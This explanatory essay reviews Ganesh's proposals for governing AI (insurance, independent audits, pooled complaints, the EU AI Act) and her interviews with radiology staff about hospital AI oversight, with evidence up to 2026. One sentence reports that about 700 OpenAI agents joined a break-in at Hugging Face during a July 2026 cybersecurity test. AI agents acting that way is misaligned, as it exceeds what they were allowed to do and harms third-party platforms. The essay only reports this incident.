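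Ganesh would also use insurance carefully. It can help governments that lack money for inspectors, because insurers have a reason to check the risks they cover. But it also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. She points to mortgage insurance in the American housing boom as an example. An AI company with generous cover might likewise test its products less. Insurers could also attract the riskiest companies if they cannot tell which systems are dangerous, a problem economists call adverse selection. In 2023 Ganesh found little discussion of insurance for AI.

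She also warns that audits work only if the auditor is independent. Her examples are the energy company Enron, whose accounts misled investors before it collapsed in 2001, and Boeing's 737 MAX, which American regulators certified before two fatal crashes. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 also lacked independence, because the owners whose boats they inspected paid them. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor would have the same problem.

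Ganesh proposes the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database of consumer complaints as a model for pooling reports of harm from AI. A regulator may see one complaint about a refused loan as bad luck, but would have a reason to investigate 500 similar complaints about one lender. People report only the harms they notice, so Ganesh also wants governments to make sure that people learn when a system has made a decision about them and why.

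### Three problems she considers new

Ganesh thinks history gives less help with three features of AI.

Developers publish many open-source AI models for anyone to download and adapt. Food also passes through many hands, but governments license the producers and sellers and send inspectors. The AI supply chain had no such system in 2023. The law tended to hold the final user liable, even though trade secrets might prevent an inspection and the user might not know the risks. Ganesh suggests certifying models whose developers have considered later uses, and licences that forbid harmful uses. She also wants governments to set stricter rules for the AI they buy. The licences are probably the weakest of these measures, because someone who wants to misuse a free model can ignore its terms.

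When a tool has many uses, deciding which are legitimate is hard. A radiologist can use the same software to decide which scans to read first or to check scans she has already read. A mistake in the first use might delay an urgent patient, while in the second she has already formed her own opinion. Approving the software does not settle which use is safe, so doctors also need guidelines. Ganesh later explored this problem in interviews with hospital staff. She would ban some uses outright, such as those based on pseudoscience. Public bodies should also ask whether AI improves on their current procedure before they buy it.

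People can challenge a decision more effectively as a group, both in court and in politics. But when a system tailors each decision to one person, those it harms may never learn that others were refused for the same reason. Ganesh therefore wants a government body to collect complaints. She also mentions Britain's police super-complaints, which let designated organisations raise a pattern of harm on behalf of the public.

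Ganesh admits that her approach has limits. Policymakers who look to the past may miss creative solutions or repeat old failures. They may also address only the harms that earlier laws covered and overlook under-studied harms in marginalised communities.

### How the 2023 proposals look in late 2026

Ganesh also argued that exaggerated claims about AI drew too much attention to the long-term threat of superintelligent machines. In March 2023, she thought human-level AI was unlikely within three to five years and was unsure whether it was possible at all.

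AI has since advanced quickly but unevenly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. But when Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), they achieved only 15% and 2% of the gain from a recent human method. Ganesh's forecast could therefore still prove right, but her suggestion that the long-term threat was a distraction is harder to defend. According to an investigation by the evaluator METR (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

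New state laws require companies to report severe incidents involving the most advanced AI models. California has required reports within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require them within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws adopt part of Ganesh's idea, but each covers only one state, and neither creates the pooled record she wanted of everyday harms, such as wrongful arrests and mistaken loan refusals.

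The European Union has answered some of her criticisms of its draft AI Act. She objected that the draft sorted systems into somewhat arbitrary levels of risk, when the danger often depends on how people use a system. She also thought it neglected people subject to AI decisions, such as loan applicants. And she warned that human oversight could shift blame to an employee who lacked the knowledge or control to prevent a mistake.

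The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept the risk levels, but it also requires human overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26) and allows people to complain to a regulator (Article 85). Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the part AI played in it. This right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, so it would help a European in the position of the woman refused a car loan. It does not cover people harmed by systems not on the list.

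## Interviews with hospital staff about AI governance

A law can require organisations to oversee the AI they use, but people in each organisation still have to decide who does the work. *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) examines how hospitals decide this in radiology, the medical specialty that reads scans. Its subject is bottom-up, or "grassroots", governance.

They chose radiology because it has adopted AI more than any other part of medicine, and the United States and the United Kingdom because they lead the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in developing and adopting medical AI.

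### How Ganesh ran the interviews

Ganesh interviewed 22 people, 11 in each country, from 15 institutions. Eight were radiologists. The paper calls another eight "radiation oncologists", which usually means doctors who treat cancer with radiation but here includes medical physicists and clinical scientists, who test and maintain scanning and treatment equipment. The others were three researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator.

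Ganesh found the 22 interviewees through professional contacts, conferences, social media and recommendations from earlier participants. The paper describes all 22 as having experience of AI governance, but by its own count six had no governance role. Of the other 16, five worked on governance in their own hospital, five in a professional society, five in both and one in regulation.

Ganesh held the interviews by video call between March 2024 and March 2025, and each lasted 45 to 60 minutes. She asked participants how they used AI, what worried them about it, how far they were responsible for its results, and how hospitals, professional societies and regulators could govern it better. She had revised the questions after trying them on two clinicians.

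Ganesh labelled all the transcripts herself, marking passages by theme and going back and forth between the themes and existing theories of responsibility and institutions. The final list had 144 labels. Her co-authors commented on the list, and one of them checked two randomly chosen interviews. Ganesh and colleagues published the study in October 2025.

### What "Wild West" refers to

The title comes from a medical physicist at an American teaching hospital, who told Ganesh that "AI is the Wild West in medicine" and that "some hospitals may not have any governance at all". The physicist's own hospital was still writing its policy.

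In both countries, national regulators set requirements for testing a medical AI device before a company can sell it. But a device that passes may still perform badly at a particular hospital, because its accuracy depends on how closely the local patients resemble those in its training data. Regulators also see little of how doctors use a device once they have it. The "Wild West" refers to this later stage, where each hospital makes its own rules or has none.

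Ganesh and colleagues were surprised to find as much variation in Britain as in America, since the National Health Service (NHS) is relatively centralised. The British government paid for stroke detection software in England in 2020 and later set up a fund for other AI tools. But the NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, had to install and oversee the tools with whatever staff they had. One radiologist worried that some trusts were doing this in a "slightly dodgy" way because they lacked infrastructure.

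An American radiologist gave another reason for the variation. A hospital would not expect a radiologist to use a CT scanner without training, but departments acquire AI tools one at a time, until they realise that they have five and are "not really tracking quality for any of these". Some participants wondered whether AI was a medical device or just "another piece of software".

### Committees and volunteers

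Some hospitals had a committee to decide which AI tools to use, but the committees differed in membership and power. One in America included doctors, imaging scientists, nurses, IT staff and an ethicist. One in Britain had patients as members and also consulted a separate patient panel. A medical physicist considering a broad membership worried that such a committee would be inefficient.

One American committee rarely rejected a tool. It preferred to send a proposal back for better evidence, because if it refused too firmly, "people are gonna find ways to go around it". Other committees acted more like a "toll booth" and turned away tools they thought would not be useful. A committee that can block a purchase shares responsibility for approving it, whereas one that only advises can later say that the department made the decision.

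Motivated staff usually started these committees. Ganesh and colleagues call them "governance entrepreneurs", because they invest their own time and reputation in new rules that they hope will bring benefits later. For some, this work was part of the job, but many were volunteers, and some hospitals relied on medical students and doctors in training. A British clinical scientist said they did it "because we think it's the right thing to do". Others applied for short-term grants.

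Clinical scientists also had a professional reason to take part. They check the quality of hospital equipment, but some complained that managers overlooked them when buying AI, and a place on a committee gave them a say.

Ganesh and her co-authors doubt that volunteers can keep AI safe over the long term. A hospital may lose good oversight when the enthusiastic staff who provide it leave, and hospitals without spare staff may never have it.

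### Who answers for an error

Nearly all the participants said that the clinician who uses an AI tool has final responsibility for the patient. They typically meant whoever "signed the report" or acted on it. Some cited legal liability, and others cited their duty to patients or vendors' refusal to accept responsibility. A few thought the hospital or the vendor should share the responsibility. One clinical scientist thought nobody should be responsible "if everyone's done their best and acts in good faith".

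Participants were less sure about tools that work more independently. Several American radiologists said they would look to the car industry to see how the law develops. Even current tools can disrupt the usual division of work. A British radiologist described cases in which software reported bleeding in the brain and a radiologist found none, but the treating doctor had also seen the software's result. In one case, the doctor insisted that the radiologist phone a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm there was no bleed.

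Participants agreed much less about who should check that a tool keeps working. Some wanted each department to do it, while others preferred the NHS or an independent body. A British clinical scientist, thinking of a trust with hundreds of tools, asked whether the task belonged to a central group or to the departments, and said, "I don't know the answer really." Another participant said that hospitals put so much work into approving a tool that monitoring it becomes "an afterthought".

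### One tool from purchase to missed finding

This case is invented, but most of its steps come from problems participants described. Suppose an English hospital buys software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologists' queue.

In an example purchase, a radiologist asks for the software and the purchasing team scores the vendor's written evidence, but nobody tries the software on the hospital's own scans. One British radiologist told Ganesh that the legally agreed purchasing process had no real mechanism for such a test. The radiologist in the example is reassured by the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European legal requirements. A clinical scientist had to explain to a colleague who made this mistake that "just because it's CE marked doesn't mean it works". If the software works poorly for the local patients, the vendor, the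 purchasing team and the radiologist have all contributed to the problem.

The hospital then asks to run the software in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real scans without affecting anyone's care. Vendors are often reluctant to allow trials, and participants did not know how long one should last. This vendor agrees to a month. If 20 patients have a bleed in that time, software that misses one bleed in ten still has a 12% chance of finding all 20. The committee approves the software.

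A year later the hospital replaces its scanner. The new images look slightly different, and the software begins to miss more bleeds. The committee had asked for monthly reports, but the trainee who volunteered to write them has moved to another hospital. The department and the committee each think the other is monitoring the software. Some hospitals leave monitoring to the vendor. An American radiologist said their hospital did so because it lacked the resources to check the software itself.

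One night the software fails to flag a small bleed, so the patient's scan waits for three hours behind less urgent ones. The radiologist who finally reads it has come to rely on the software. She sees nothing wrong and signs the report.

Most participants would hold this radiologist responsible, because she signed. But she did not know that the software had got worse, and she had no control over how the hospital bought or monitored it. Ganesh and colleagues warn that clinicians may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". They would take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

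The three-hour wait happened before she saw the scan, so her signature does not account for it either. That part of the harm is closer to a responsibility gap. On Kiener's view, many people must answer for it, but the hospital still needs to decide who will explain the delay to the patient and who will get the software fixed.

### What the participants recommended

Too many organisations were issuing guidance, so participants wanted it to be clearer. One American radiologist compared these organisations to a dog that marks as much of the neighbourhood as it can. A British colleague wanted a single body to make sure AI is safe across the NHS.

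Participants also wanted better training, so that staff would neither believe everything a vendor told them nor follow the software blindly. One suggested adding AI to the exams that American radiologists take to qualify. But participants disagreed about whether hospitals, professional societies or governments should provide the training.

Hospitals could also tell each other how well their tools work. "There's really not a Consumer Reports that exists right now for AI," an American radiologist said, referring to the magazine that tests household products. Fear of being sued or damaging their reputations discourages hospitals from publishing such results. A few participants thought hospitals should tell patients when AI is part of their care.

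Participants broadly wanted national bodies to give consistent advice and hospitals to test tools on their own patients, but they disagreed about who should handle monitoring. This division of work could cause conflict if the national advice became compulsory, because a rule written for every hospital may not suit a particular hospital's patients. But if each hospital decides for itself, poorer hospitals will probably have weaker safeguards.

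Ganesh and colleagues suggest grants for hospitals that cannot afford a governance committee, and central monitoring that vendors could help pay for. They admit that this would make AI more expensive, although hospitals often buy it to save money. The grants seem more important, because a hospital with no one to test software can't follow even good advice.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

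Interviews like these are good for finding out what problems exist and how people reason about them. For example, one committee avoids saying no because doctors might ignore it, which a survey that asked only whether a hospital has an AI committee would not reveal. The authors report that by the end of the 22 interviews they were no longer hearing new themes.

The interviews cannot show how common any of these practices are. All but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which usually adopt technology early and have more money than other hospitals. Their accounts of poorer hospitals came from conversations with colleagues. The sample also favours people who care about governance, who may notice failings that other staff would consider minor. These biases have opposite effects, so it is hard to tell whether the interviews make governance look better or worse than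 it is.

The interviews also can't show whether governance protects patients, because nobody compared missed diagnoses in hospitals with and without a committee. Ganesh did not interview patients either, although they are the decision subjects and she had criticised the draft EU law for neglecting such people.

### Other evidence from hospitals

A much larger American survey is more reassuring. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from over 2,000 hospitals for the federal health department. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% had checked at least some of their tools after installing them, and 58% had checked all or most. Two-thirds had a committee or task force for evaluating predictive AI.

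These results contradict the interviews less than they seem to. The survey covers software built into patient records, such as tools that predict who will become seriously ill, but not tools that read scans. Hospitals described their own practices, and only 51% of those invited replied. A single check a month after installation could count as monitoring. At another 18% of the hospitals, the respondent did not know whether the hospital monitored its tools, though the survey went to the person who knew most about its technology.

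In 74% of the surveyed hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating AI. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. This works if each has a different job, but otherwise each can assume that someone else is doing the work, as the department and the committee did in the example above.

British evidence is closer to what Ganesh heard. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the £21 million NHS fund her participants mentioned, which paid for AI to read chest scans in 66 trusts. The evaluators conducted 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

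They found that each trust had its own approval process and forms, so staff had to repeat the same work for each one. The NHS had expected to start using the tools in December 2023, but by June 2025 only 43 of the trusts were using them. Senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed, and the training did not address this. Seven of the ten networks of trusts in the evaluation struggled to supply the data needed to show whether the tools helped.

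In the NHS programme, unlike in the invented hospital, staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before they looked at the software's. This safeguard makes it harder to rely on the software, but it does not prevent delays when the software also prioritises the scans, as it did in eight of the ten networks.

Since the interviews, the profession has begun to provide some of what participants asked for. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved guidance that tells departments to set up a governance group, test tools locally and define when to stop using one. On 1 December it launched an accreditation programme that will assess how well departments do this, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027 (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). Hospitals can also report AI errors to a shared network run by the patient safety organisation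 ECRI (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026).

The College also has a registry, Assess-AI, that lets a hospital compare its tools' performance with national averages. This is close to the pooled data that participants wanted, and a hospital would notice if its software suddenly began to disagree with its radiologists more often. But the registry compares the software's results with the radiologists' reports, so it would count the example, where the software and the radiologist both missed the bleed, as agreement.
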